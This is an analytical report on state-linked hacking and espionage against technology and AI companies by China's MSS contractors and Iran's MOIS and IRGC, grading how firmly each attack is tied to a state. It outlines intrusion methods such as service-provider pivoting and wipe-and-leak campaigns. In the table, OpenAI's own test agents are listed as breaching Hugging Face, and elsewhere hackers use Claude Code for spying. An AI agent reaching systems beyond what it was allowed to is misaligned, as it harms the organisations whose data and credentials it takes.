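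Prosecutors say that Yin hacked to pay for personal purchases and that Zhou discussed prices with others. The money-laundering charge lists about $466 in bitcoin payments for rented servers, while the victims' repairs cost millions. The $466 leaves out the hackers' time and their other servers, but it suggests that this kind of theft requires little equipment. Someone also used a server linked to Yin to search a foreign conglomerate's network for folders with names such as "Warship Design Centers".

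That indictment doesn't mention the MSS. Its closest link to the state is an unnamed former member of the Chinese military whose account paid for some of the servers. In its announcement of the charges, the Justice Department (2025) added that Zhou had sold some of Yin's data through i-Soon, but that only some of the pair's customers had ties to the Chinese government or military. Yet in the same announcement Edward Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, said the defendants "have been hacking for the Chinese government for years". His words suggest a closer relationship than selling to a middleman whose customers include the state.

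There is some evidence of a closer relationship. Yin and his partners had set up an account that controlled servers used in the break-in at the US Treasury in late 2024. The Treasury would be an odd target for a thief with no government buyer in mind, though prosecutors do not name a buyer.

The Justice Department says that hackers working on speculation break into many targets, leave the machines they enter open to other intruders, and sell other buyers any data the government doesn't want. A technology company can therefore lose data to these hackers even if no Chinese official wants it.

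### APT10: one service provider, many customers

The 2018 case against a group called APT10 concerns a method of reaching many companies through one. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2018) charges Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, who worked for the Tianjin company Huaying Haitai, over hacking that began around 2006.

At first the group attacked victims individually. For example, it sent a helicopter manufacturer an email that seemed to come from a communications technology company, with the subject line "C17 Antenna problems" and a Word file about load testing. Opening the file installed software that let the hackers control the computer. Other programs recorded what people typed, including passwords. In this way the group entered the networks of more than 45 companies and government agencies in at least 12 American states and took hundreds of gigabytes of data. The companies worked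 in fields including aviation, satellites, communications and computer processors.

From about 2014 it also went after managed service providers, companies that look after other organisations' computers remotely. The attack had several steps:

1. The hackers broke into the provider and installed malicious programs disguised as ordinary system files.
2. They stole the passwords of the provider's administrators.
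3. They used those passwords to log in to other machines at the provider and at its clients, through the Remote Desktop feature that technicians use to control a distant computer.
4. They packed the data they wanted into encrypted files and often moved it to the provider's computers or another client's before sending it out.
5. They usually deleted the stolen files from the machines they had used, so that investigators would struggle to work out what was missing.

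The hackers didn't need to put malicious software on the clients' computers, and their activity could look like the IT supplier's normal work. They reached clients in at least 12 countries through one provider with offices in New York. The clients included a global bank, three telecommunications or consumer electronics companies, a biotechnology company and a mining company. A business with good security could still lose data this way, and an AI developer takes the same risk if it gives an outside firm administrator passwords.

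The evidence for the MSS link is much weaker than the evidence about the method. Prosecutors say that the two men "acted in association with" the ministry's Tianjin bureau, but they don't identify an officer or describe an order or a payment. The group worked in an office and mostly during Chinese business hours, which fits a salaried team but is little evidence of who paid the salaries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly blamed China, SecurityWeek reported, so the allies had either seen secret evidence or were relying on Washington's claims. The public evidence supports "contracted", the third rung, at most, and only if the prosecutors can be trusted.

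### The Exchange server attacks and Xu Zewei

Prosecutors say far more about the MSS in the case of Xu Zewei, who worked for the company Shanghai Powerock Network. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, officers of the ministry's Shanghai bureau supervised his hacking in 2020 and 2021. On 19 February 2020, Xu allegedly told one of them that he had broken into the network of a university in southern Texas. Three days later, the officer told him to target the mailboxes of specific virologists and immunologists studying COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had the contents. If prosecutors can prove this exchange, the theft belongs on the fourth rung, "directed", because an official chose the mailboxes.

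The larger campaign began in late 2020. Xu and others allegedly exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which organisations use to handle email, and left a web shell on each server, a small program that let them control it remotely. Microsoft disclosed the campaign in March 2021, calling the group behind it Hafnium, and released fixes. Hundreds of web shells were still on American servers at the end of that month, and in April the Justice Department announced a court-approved operation to remove them. In July the United States and its partners attributed the campaign to the MSS.

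The FBI says that Hafnium broke into more than 12,700 American organisations, but officials haven't said how many of those break-ins they attribute to Xu. Two of his alleged victims are another Texas university and a law firm with offices around the world. At the law firm, Xu and his partners allegedly searched mailboxes for terms including "Chinese sources" and "MSS". Searching for what Americans know about the ministry looks more like counter-intelligence than theft for money.

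Prosecutors say that Xu reported his successes to one officer on 28 February 2021, and that the officer told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. The bureau was apparently tracking several break-ins. But the published examples don't show that officers picked the thousands of servers in the campaign. Officers may have paid for the results of a broad sweep, in which case much of the Exchange campaign would be "contracted" and only parts of it "directed".

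The rung for Xu's work also depends on what kind of company Powerock was. The Justice Department calls it one of many "enabling" companies that hacked for the government. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, calls it a likely front company for state spying. If the MSS set Powerock up as a front, Xu was closer to an MSS employee, and his work might belong on the fifth rung, "carried out by officers". Public evidence doesn't settle whether Powerock was a front.

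Prosecutors filed the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2023) in secret that November. Italian authorities arrested Xu at the department's request in July 2025, as he got off a plane from China in Milan, and Italy extradited him in April 2026. His lawyer said he had pleaded not guilty to all charges, according to TechCrunch's *Hacker who allegedly carried out cyberattacks for China is extradited to US*. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, director of another Shanghai technology company, was still free in October, when the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts, according to Greig's *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker* (2026).

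### Xu Yanjun and the engineers

The MSS also approaches people who already have access to a company's secrets. An American court convicted Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer, over his efforts to recruit aviation engineers. An engineer who agrees to help can copy a design or describe it, and the security team may see nothing unusual.

The link to the state is much simpler in this case than in the hacking cases. The defendant worked for the ministry himself, so nobody had to trace an internet address to a contractor and the contractor to a bureau. His operation belongs on the fifth rung, "carried out by officers". His lawyers could also challenge the evidence in court, which lawyers for the defendants still in China have not had the chance to do.

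### What the QTFY advisory says about the MSS

The FBI and its partners name the MSS in their August 2026 advisory on QTFY, and they identify two MSS units that did business with the Nanjing company behind the group. Unit 9086, in Guangxi, also had two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. Unit 0718 also had a business relationship with a Sichuan company associated with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese hacking group. These connections suggest that MSS units look for work from several contractors, much as i-Soon looked for business from several bureaus.

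In a press release the same day, the NSA (2026) called the group only "China-linked" and didn't mention the MSS.

### How far can outsiders trust the American account?

The Chinese government rejects such accusations, usually in general terms, as its embassy did in December 2026 when it said that China opposes hacking. A general denial doesn't address the dates, mailboxes and instructions from particular officers given in an indictment. But prosecutors rarely have to prove those details in court. All twelve people charged in March 2025 were at large when the Justice Department announced the charges, and FDD calls Xu Zewei's appearance before an American court rare. If his case goes to trial, his lawyers can challenge the alleged exchanges with the Shanghai bureau. Outsiders can at least compare the i-Soon charges with the company's leaked documents.

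Dark Reading's *APT10 Indictments Show Expansion of MSP Targeting, Cloud Hopper Campaign* reports that security experts also wondered what difference the APT10 charges would make. The group's history suggests that publicity has a limited effect. Prosecutors say that it dropped its internet domains soon after a public report exposed them in 2007, and switched to new domains and new versions of its malware after another report in 2017, but kept hacking each time.

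A more serious objection is that contractors may act for themselves, and American prosecutors concede much of it. They say that hackers often chose victims speculatively and sold some of the data to buyers outside the government. So a Chinese contractor's presence on a company's network isn't enough to show that the MSS sent him. But the ministry may still be partly responsible, because a bureau that pays up to $75,000 for a stolen mailbox gives contractors a good reason to steal more.

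## How does Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security work against companies?

Hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry, the MOIS, steal companies' email, and they often then publish it, wipe the victim's computers and boast about the attack in the name of an invented activist group. They can therefore get what they want even from a company that holds no secrets. Chinese contractors who read a company's email for the MSS, by contrast, usually hope that the company never finds out.

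### Break in, steal, wipe, publish

In March 2026 American authorities seized four websites that they said the MOIS had been using. The FBI found that the sites shared a "playbook", according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations*. It combined destructive attacks on computers with "faketivist" campaigns, in which made-up activists publish stolen data. An attack that uses the whole playbook has four steps:

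1. The hackers get into the network with a stolen or guessed password, a fake email or software update, or a known flaw that the owner hasn't fixed.
2. They copy emails, documents and personal details.
3. They wipe computers so that the victim can't work.
4. They publish some of the data under an activist name, with a political grievance and often a threat.

Many attacks leave out the third step, and the first rarely takes much skill. In *Iran's cyber attack strategy is 'perfect weapon' against US*, Combs quotes Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, who thinks that Iranian attacks aren't particularly sophisticated but succeed because of old systems, weak passwords and devices that didn't need to be online. Prompt updates and a second proof of identity at login, which belong to RAND's first two security levels, would probably stop a fair number of these attacks.

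In 2022, MOIS hackers used one of the seized sites to claim responsibility for stealing documents from the Albanian government. Albania had supported Mujahedeen e-Khalq, an exiled group that has called for the overthrow of Iran's rulers. By posing as a separate group, the ministry could punish Albania publicly without admitting its role. Google's analysts, writing about attacks on Israeli defence companies, judged that such campaigns also aim to frighten employees and weaken public trust, according to Malay Mail's *Who is Handala?* (2026).

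The contrast with the MSS has exceptions. The Exchange campaign that American officials blame on the MSS was conspicuous, leaving web shells on thousands of servers. Iranian hackers can also be patient. Tehran Times' *Handala's digital storm topples US-Israeli cyber supremacy* claims that one group went undetected in an Israeli research institute for years before publishing its emails. So a company that finds an intruder in its mail server may not know at first whether it faces quiet spying or the first stage of a public attack.

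### The attack on Stryker

Stryker is a medical technology company in Michigan with more than 50,000 employees. On 11 March 2026, eleven days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an attack disrupted tens of thousands of its computers and halted much of its work worldwide, according to NDTV's *Iran Avenges Minab School Massacre With Devastating Data Wipe Attack On US*. SecurityWeek reports that thousands of systems were wiped. The disruption lasted for weeks, according to a Washington Post report cited in Stephen N R's *From FBI chief to US jails* (2026).

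The Handala persona, named after a cartoon character who represents the Palestinian people, claimed responsibility and presented the attack as revenge for a missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The hackers said they had taken 51 terabytes of data and wiped more than 200,000 systems. The second figure would mean nearly four devices for every employee, which is possible if it includes servers and phones but looks high. Copying 51 terabytes would take almost five days over a gigabit connection, so either Stryker missed days of heavy traffic, the hackers had a faster connection, or they exaggerated.

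The accounts also differ on how the hackers did it. The Justice Department describes a "destructive malware attack". Tehran Times, which openly supports Handala, says the hackers took over administrator logins for Microsoft Intune, a service companies use to manage employees' devices, and sent the command to wipe them. That command is a normal feature meant for lost or stolen laptops, so antivirus software would not be expected to block it. Limits on outgoing data would not stop a wipe either, but if Tehran Times is right, one of RAND's level 3 measures, requiring more than one person to approve a sensitive action, might have prevented much of the damage.

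On the same day, Handala claimed an attack on Verifone, which makes card payment machines, and called it a response to air strikes on banking infrastructure. The group seems to have picked Verifone partly because its business is related to banking.

### How firm is the link to the ministry?

Two claims need separate evidence: that Handala attacked Stryker, and that the MOIS is behind Handala. For the first, the main public evidence is the group's own boast. Hackers sometimes take credit for other people's work, but here the claim came on the day of the attack, and the Justice Department lists it among "hacks conducted by the group". (Its statement doesn't name Stryker, but the date and the description of the victim match.)

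To link the group to the MOIS, the FBI pointed to leak sites that the four domains had in common, Iranian internet addresses and shared methods. Gil Messing of Check Point, an Israeli security company, said before the seizure that his firm had tracked the group for years and believed it worked for the MOIS. Check Point calls the hackers Void Manticore. They are also known as Red Sandstorm and Banished Kitten, names in the style of Microsoft and CrowdStrike. The FBI's evidence persuaded a court to allow the seizure, which requires much less proof than a trial. But the American government and Check Point reached the same conclusion, and it is probably right.

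According to Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026), a Telegram channel affiliated with the IRGC confirmed that Yahya Hosseini Panjaki had commanded Handala. This is only weak evidence that Handala is more than a volunteer group, because a volunteer group could also have a commander and Israel National News is partisan.

The Justice Department calls the Handala sites "MOIS-controlled". The leaks belong on the fifth rung of the ladder of state involvement, "carried out by officers", if ministry staff ran the sites, and on the third, "contracted", if the ministry paid someone else to run them.

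### Patel's emails and the CHOSEN BRICK spyware

On 27 March, eight days after the seizure, Handala published photographs and letters from the personal email account of Kash Patel, the FBI's director. The FBI confirmed that hackers had targeted his email, but said the material was old and contained no government information. The leak probably had little intelligence value, but it embarrassed the agency that had just taken down Handala's websites.

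The group also kept attacking American organisations. In June it published five gigabytes of data from the California Water Service. It then denied causing an outage that cut off water to about 20,000 customers, and blamed the company's security staff. In December, Reuters reported that Handala had stolen data on jail inmates and sent bomb threats to several detention facilities. Officials in Texas, Iowa and Oklahoma confirmed that threatening messages had appeared on inmates' tablets. The hackers gave Reuters about 130 gigabytes of private messages, photographs and recordings. Seizing a website removes one place to publish, but the hackers keep their skills and the stolen files.

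The Times of Israel reports that, according to a September 2026 advisory, hackers used WhatsApp and Telegram to spread CHOSEN BRICK, spyware that the FBI attributes to the MOIS. They often posed as someone the target trusted, and in some cases sent fake medical documents, including MRI results, to get the target to install the program. The FBI had already warned about the spyware in March, but it hasn't said how many people the hackers targeted.

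Some of the dissidents and activists the ministry targeted presumably work for American companies. A spy who controls an employee's phone can read work messages on it and may get the employee's login codes. Targets can also face death threats. The Justice Department says that on about 1 March, someone using a Handala email account told two people that a Mexican drug cartel had their home addresses, and offered $250,000 for their murder. Company security teams normally protect computers, and few are prepared for an employee who receives such a threat.

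### Hackers who also work for themselves

On 24 August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned members of another group that it says the MOIS directs. The Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* names Mojtaba Ghal'eh-Kuhi and Behzad Mesri as the group's leaders since at least the summer of 2023. Three other members did most of the hacking. The Treasury alleges that since late 2023 they have taken data from American energy companies, defence contractors, health care and financial institutions, and information technology companies, and that in the summer of 2024 they also hacked local, state and federal government offices.

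The Treasury says that the group often hacks "on behalf, or for the benefit, of" the MOIS, which leaves open whether the ministry ordered a particular break-in. It also says that some members greedily put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations. In the spring of 2025, two of them stole data from an Iranian telecommunications company, and another took control of a Bitcoin wallet with over $30,000 in it. An intelligence service with full control of its hackers would be unlikely to let them steal from a company in its own country. The group looks more like the Chinese contractors who sell to the state and to anyone else who pays, though the Treasury's account has much less detail than the i-Soon indictment and no court has tested it.

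### The IRGC and the Mabna Institute

Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the IRGC, also carry out cyberattacks. American prosecutors have charged people working for companies connected to the IRGC over attacks that disabled the websites of 46 financial institutions between 2011 and 2013, according to CBS News' *A brief timeline of Iranian cyberattacks on U.S. companies*. In 2023 a group affiliated with the IRGC shut down pumping equipment at a water system in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Prosecutors also accused three IRGC employees of a campaign in 2024 that included breaking into the accounts of people associated with a presidential campaign. Like the Ministry, the IRGC disrupts and intimidates, so the style of an attack can't show which service was behind it.

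Its largest known theft was much quieter. The Mabna Institute, a Tehran company founded in about 2013, broke into universities for the IRGC, according to the Justice Department announcement reproduced in Iran Watch's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026). Its hackers used deceptive emails to target the accounts of more than 100,000 professors and got into about 8,000, at 144 American universities and 178 abroad, including some in China. They used the professors' logins to copy journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books.

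They took about 31.5 terabytes by the end of 2017. Over five years, that averages less than two megabits per second across all 322 universities combined, so most of them would have had little chance of noticing the theft from the traffic alone. One Iranian website sold stolen papers, and another sold access to foreign libraries through the professors' accounts. The Justice Department's figure of $3.4 billion is what the American universities had spent on obtaining and accessing the material, which they still had after the theft.

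In August 2026 prosecutors widened the case from nine defendants to 17 and added victims, including the television company HBO, from which Mesri allegedly demanded about $6 million in Bitcoin. The U.S. Justice Department's *Nine Iranians Charged* had already given the amount of data as more than 31 terabytes in 2018. Three defendants face charges over break-ins at private companies and at least two government bodies, partly by "password spraying", which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts so that no single account locks. Investigating and repairing those intrusions cost the victims more than $20 million.

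The three are Ghal'eh-Kuhi and two other members of the group that the Treasury links to the MOIS. Five of the six people the Treasury names in that group are also defendants in the Mabna case, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026). So the same small circle of hackers has allegedly worked for an institute that served the IRGC, for the MOIS and for itself, and one person may switch between the IRGC and the MOIS from year to year or even from day to day.

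### Missiles and data centres

The IRGC has also attacked American companies with weapons. Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck buildings of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed direct hits on two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a drone that landed nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon runs its services at several separate sites so that others can take over when one fails, but losing several sites in the same zone can leave too little capacity. On 30 April, Amazon was still telling customers that its Emirates region couldn't reliably run their applications, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

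Evidence for the later attacks is more mixed. In the spring the IRGC threatened 18 American companies and told their employees to leave their workplaces to save their lives. Bahrain's interior ministry then confirmed a fire at an Amazon site and blamed "Iranian aggression", according to Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. The IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which the Emirates denied. On 21 July it announced that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central site in Bahrain. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported no response from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States, and Amazon's status page didn't confirm the strike.

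TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate* reports that, according to Iran's Fars news agency, the first strikes deliberately targeted the data centers because they supported the American military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but nobody has independently verified that the military used the damaged buildings.

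Iranian officials have since threatened AI sites. In October Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former commander of the IRGC, told Iranian state television that many data centres and AI facilities in the region would be destroyed if the war resumed. He said Iran had "not yet" put them on its list of targets, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure*. That seems to conflict with the IRGC's own claims about Amazon. In late November he repeated the threat on CNN and predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century", but he named no site and didn't say anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century*. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* reports that Iran has also threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi.

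RAND's advice to hold few copies of a model's weights has a drawback in a region at war, because a missile can destroy the model if the company keeps all the copies in the same place.

### What Iran denies

CBS News reports that Iran has long denied any part in cyberattacks. The Iranian embassy in London didn't immediately answer questions about CHOSEN BRICK. Tehran Times presents Handala as a hacking collective and praises it as a "strategic front" of the Axis of Resistance, the alliance of Iran and the armed groups it supports. It does not admit that the government runs Handala. The IRGC, by contrast, announces its own missile strikes and sometimes claims more than anyone else can confirm.

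An attacker who denies a hack makes it harder for the victim's government to decide how to respond, and Haber counts that ambiguity among the attractions of hacking for Iran. Such denials may sometimes be true. CBS News reported that after hackers attacked water systems in Minnesota in July 2026, several American officials suspected Iran, but investigators also considered whether someone else had made the attack look Iranian. President Trump blamed "incompetence" by state officials.

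### Is the ministry interested in AI companies?

Nobody has publicly tied a break-in at an AI developer to the MOIS. The Treasury's list of victims includes "information technology companies", without naming them, and gives no indication that any was an AI laboratory. The threats against AI data centres came from the IRGC and Rezaei, not from the ministry.

AI companies still have reasons to treat the MOIS as a threat. An attacker who wants revenge or publicity chooses a company for what it stands for, and the leading AI developers are among the best-known American companies. One of them supplies a model to the military that is fighting Iran. The MOIS could do harm without copying that model, by wiping the staff's laptops, publishing an executive's emails or leaking what customers had typed into a chatbot. Handala's hackers also use scripts written with AI help to wipe data faster, according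 to NDTV, so AI companies may already have Iranian state hackers among their customers.

A warning about the MOIS is therefore a forecast based on attacks on other industries, not a report of a theft. The forecast seems reasonable, but the danger differs from the one China poses. A handful of hackers who guess passwords and steal Bitcoin on the side seem to be RAND's third class of attacker at most. A company at security level 3 should be able to keep its weights from them, but it could still lose its email, payroll and every laptop in one morning.

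## What is the evidence that states have broken into AI companies?

Nobody has publicly tied Iran's MOIS to a break-in at an AI developer, and the public evidence against China's MSS is only slightly stronger. In 2024 a group that probably worked from China tried to infect OpenAI employees' computers and apparently failed. An engineer took thousands of pages of AI secrets from Google, but prosecutors haven't shown that a government asked him to. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a foreign intelligence service copying a leading company's model weights.

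Companies wrote most of the accounts. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) and *Security Brief*, by the American e-mail security firm Proofpoint, both describe the attempt to hack AI staff, and OpenAI (2025) reported on hackers interested in Taiwan's chip industry. CrowdStrike (2026) counted intrusions across the technology industry. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in at the company, which is based in New York and hosts AI models and datasets. The Google theft also went to trial, and the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the case from the prosecution's side.

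The table leaves out the 2009–10 break-in at Google, which came long before today's AI models. It also leaves out the hackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code for spying, because they didn't have to break into Anthropic to do it.

The last column grades the evidence linking each attack to a state. "Firm" means government agencies and independent researchers name the same state. "Moderate" means one security firm names a country and outsiders can check only part of its evidence. "Weak" means investigators see signs pointing to a country but don't show that its government was behind the attack.

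| Target | Date | What the intruder reached | Who says so | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2022 to April 2023 | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | Justice Department, a jury and a judge | Weak: possible benefit to China, no proven order |
| Staff of OpenAI | May 2024 | No company mailbox | OpenAI and Proofpoint | Weak: "suspected China-based" hackers |
| Taiwan's chip industry | 2025 | No theft reported | OpenAI | Weak: signs of work for Chinese intelligence |
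| More than 100 American companies | Up to June 2025 | Remote jobs and some company data | Justice Department, FBI and CrowdStrike | Firm: North Korea |
| Unnamed North American technology companies | April 2025 to March 2026 | Lasting access to networks | CrowdStrike | Moderate: China |
| Axios, a widely used code package | April 2025 to March 2026 | The package, and probably many of its users | CrowdStrike | Moderate: North Korea |
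| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Hugging Face and OpenAI | None: OpenAI's own test agents |

Only three rows concern companies known for AI, and their links to a state are rated "weak" at best. The strongest link to a state is in a row about people who mostly wanted to earn salaries.

### One phishing campaign, reported twice

In May 2024 a group sent phishing e-mails (deceptive messages meant to make someone reveal a password or open a malicious file) to OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the shortcut inside would have seen a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages. In the background, the shortcut would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets its operator run commands on the victim's computer,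 take screenshots and copy files.

OpenAI learned of the campaign from what it calls a credible source, whose security team had spotted the e-mails. OpenAI then contacted the employees and found that its defences had kept the messages out of their company mailboxes. It is less explicit about the messages sent to personal addresses, which a company's filters don't normally cover.

Proofpoint describes a campaign from the same month that used the same malware and file name. It targeted fewer than ten people, who all seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint doesn't name the organisation, but OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the e-mail. The two reports therefore almost certainly describe the same campaign, and counting them as two attacks would overstate the evidence.

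The link to China rests mainly on language and tools. SugarGh0st is a modified version of Gh0stRAT, a program that Chinese-speaking hackers have typically used. Cisco's Talos researchers suggested in 2023 that SugarGh0st's operators worked in Chinese, and Proofpoint found the same traces in earlier campaigns but had no further evidence to add. Proofpoint calls the group UNK_SweetSpecter, using the prefix for clusters it hasn't yet seen often enough to give a regular number. The group's earlier targets included an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. Either an intelligence service or a contractor hoping to sell to one might choose those targets.

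Proofpoint thinks, with good reason, that the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The lure was about an AI tool, the sender asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel", and the recipients were AI specialists. Proofpoint also notes that the attack coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to restrict Chinese access to generative AI, but this is weaker evidence. Proofpoint's own list shows that it first saw the malicious files that same day, so the hackers had probably prepared them before the article came out. They may have been reacting to earlier restrictions, or the timing may be a coincidence.

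News coverage linked the phishing attempt more closely to the Chinese government than OpenAI did. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, wrote that the attempt revived concerns about "bad actors in Beijing". OpenAI had called the group only "suspected China-based", which could describe an MSS bureau, a contractor such as i-Soon or a thief who hadn't yet found a buyer. Proofpoint said it couldn't tie the campaigns to a specific state objective with high confidence.

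The attempt also took few resources. The hackers used a free e-mail account, a variant of old malware and addresses that mostly seem to have been public. One capable person could have done this in a few weeks, which would put the attempt in the second of RAND's five classes of attacker. If the MSS was behind it, the ministry put very little effort into this operation against OpenAI.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

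Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, already had a login to its network when he began copying confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022. The reported totals differ depending on what is counted. The Justice Department reports more than 2,000 pages, Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites the more than 1,000 files alleged in the 2025 indictment.

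The files described the chips that Google designs for AI, the software that lets thousands of them work together as one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data between them. The files would have helped someone build a data centre for training large models. The Justice Department's account doesn't mention model weights.

Around June 2022, while he was copying the files, Ding was discussing the post of chief technology officer at Rongshu, a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He didn't tell Google about either company. According to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded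 the files to his own computer.

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison and doesn't have to involve a foreign government. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, and the thief must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding argued before the trial that prosecutors couldn't use the espionage law because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the text of the law doesn't require sponsorship or coordination, Courthouse News reports.

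A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, but it did not find that a Chinese spy had sent him. The FBI's head of counter-intelligence said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", a stronger claim than the jury had to decide.

In August, Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but left his seven theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that the evidence couldn't show beyond a reasonable doubt what Ding knew or intended about benefits to the Chinese government between May 2022 and April 2023.

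Some of the prosecution's most striking evidence dates from after that period. Zhisuan's document about building a computing platform "suited to China's national conditions" is from November 2023. Ding also applied in late 2023 to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government programme that encourages skilled people to bring their expertise to China. He wrote that he wanted to help the country reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But he wrote this when applying for government money, and he may have had only a job in mind a year earlier.

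Prosecutors reply that the trial evidence also showed Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. The Justice Department is appealing, and the appeals court could restore the espionage convictions. In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. He called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and said the usual range of zero to six months didn't reflect how serious it was.

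On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. None of the five is an intelligence agency. The department accuses Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in the theft of trade secrets or benefiting from it. It says MiraclePlus, a programme that invests in start-ups, gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a share of the company, and it penalised MiraclePlus and three companies it links to MiraclePlus over that investment. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

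Ding's case reaches at most the second rung, "encouraged", on the ladder of state involvement. A talent plan rewards people who bring know-how home, and some officials may not ask where it came from. Theft encouraged this way can damage a company as much as theft a state orders, but the state's role is much harder to prove. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes what remains of the case as "serious but ordinary".

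### Chips, code and hired hands

AI developers depend on chips that other companies design and make, so a spy might learn a lot from those companies. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Their activity overlapped with groups that two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, already tracked, and at least one address linked to a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI says the users wrote in Chinese and showed "hallmarks" of operations that serve Chinese intelligence requirements.

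The evidence of state involvement is slightly better here than in the attempt on OpenAI's own staff, because three companies saw parts of the same activity. But hallmarks show only that the activity resembled a state's work, and phishing messages aren't evidence that anything was stolen.

In other chip cases from 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee, and American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over alleged smuggling and exports to China. Smuggling hardware through a sale doesn't require breaking into a computer, though The Next Web groups these cases with Ding's as signs of the same anxiety.

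The clearest examples of a state getting inside technology companies come from North Korea. Its workers use stolen or invented identities to get remote IT jobs, sometimes with help from people in the United States, and their pay goes to the regime. According to TechInformed, the Justice Department said in June 2025 that the workers had gotten jobs at more than 100 American companies, and the FBI had already warned that some of them copied confidential data. CrowdStrike, which uses "Chollima" as its label for North Korean groups, calls these workers FAMOUS CHOLLIMA and thinks they mainly want money.

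A person on the payroll with a working login is an insider in RAND's terms, whatever his motive. An AI company that hires remote staff quickly could employ one without knowing it. The Justice Department's total covers American companies of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether any AI company has done so.

CrowdStrike says that another North Korean group, STARDUST CHOLLIMA, compromised Axios, a free package of code that programmers download about 100 million times a week and build into their own software. Tampering with such a package can expose every organisation that installs the altered version, and CrowdStrike thinks that millions of users were probably exposed. CrowdStrike's summary doesn't single out AI companies, but they write a lot of software and have no special protection against this kind of attack.

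### CrowdStrike's 58 per cent

In June 2026 CrowdStrike reported that groups linked to China had carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026. TechInformed gives the shares as 58.5 per cent for China, 22 per cent for North Korea, 14.6 per cent for Iran and 4.9 per cent for Russia. The figure for China covers intrusions against technology companies generally, so it does not measure Chinese theft from AI companies.

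"Technology" here covers computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software. The category presumably includes AI laboratories, but it also includes firms that run other companies' payroll systems. Some of the attacks have purposes unrelated to AI. CrowdStrike says that Chinese groups also break into technology companies to reach their customers, as APT10 did. One group, SUNRISE PANDA, targeted e-mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might carry government messages.

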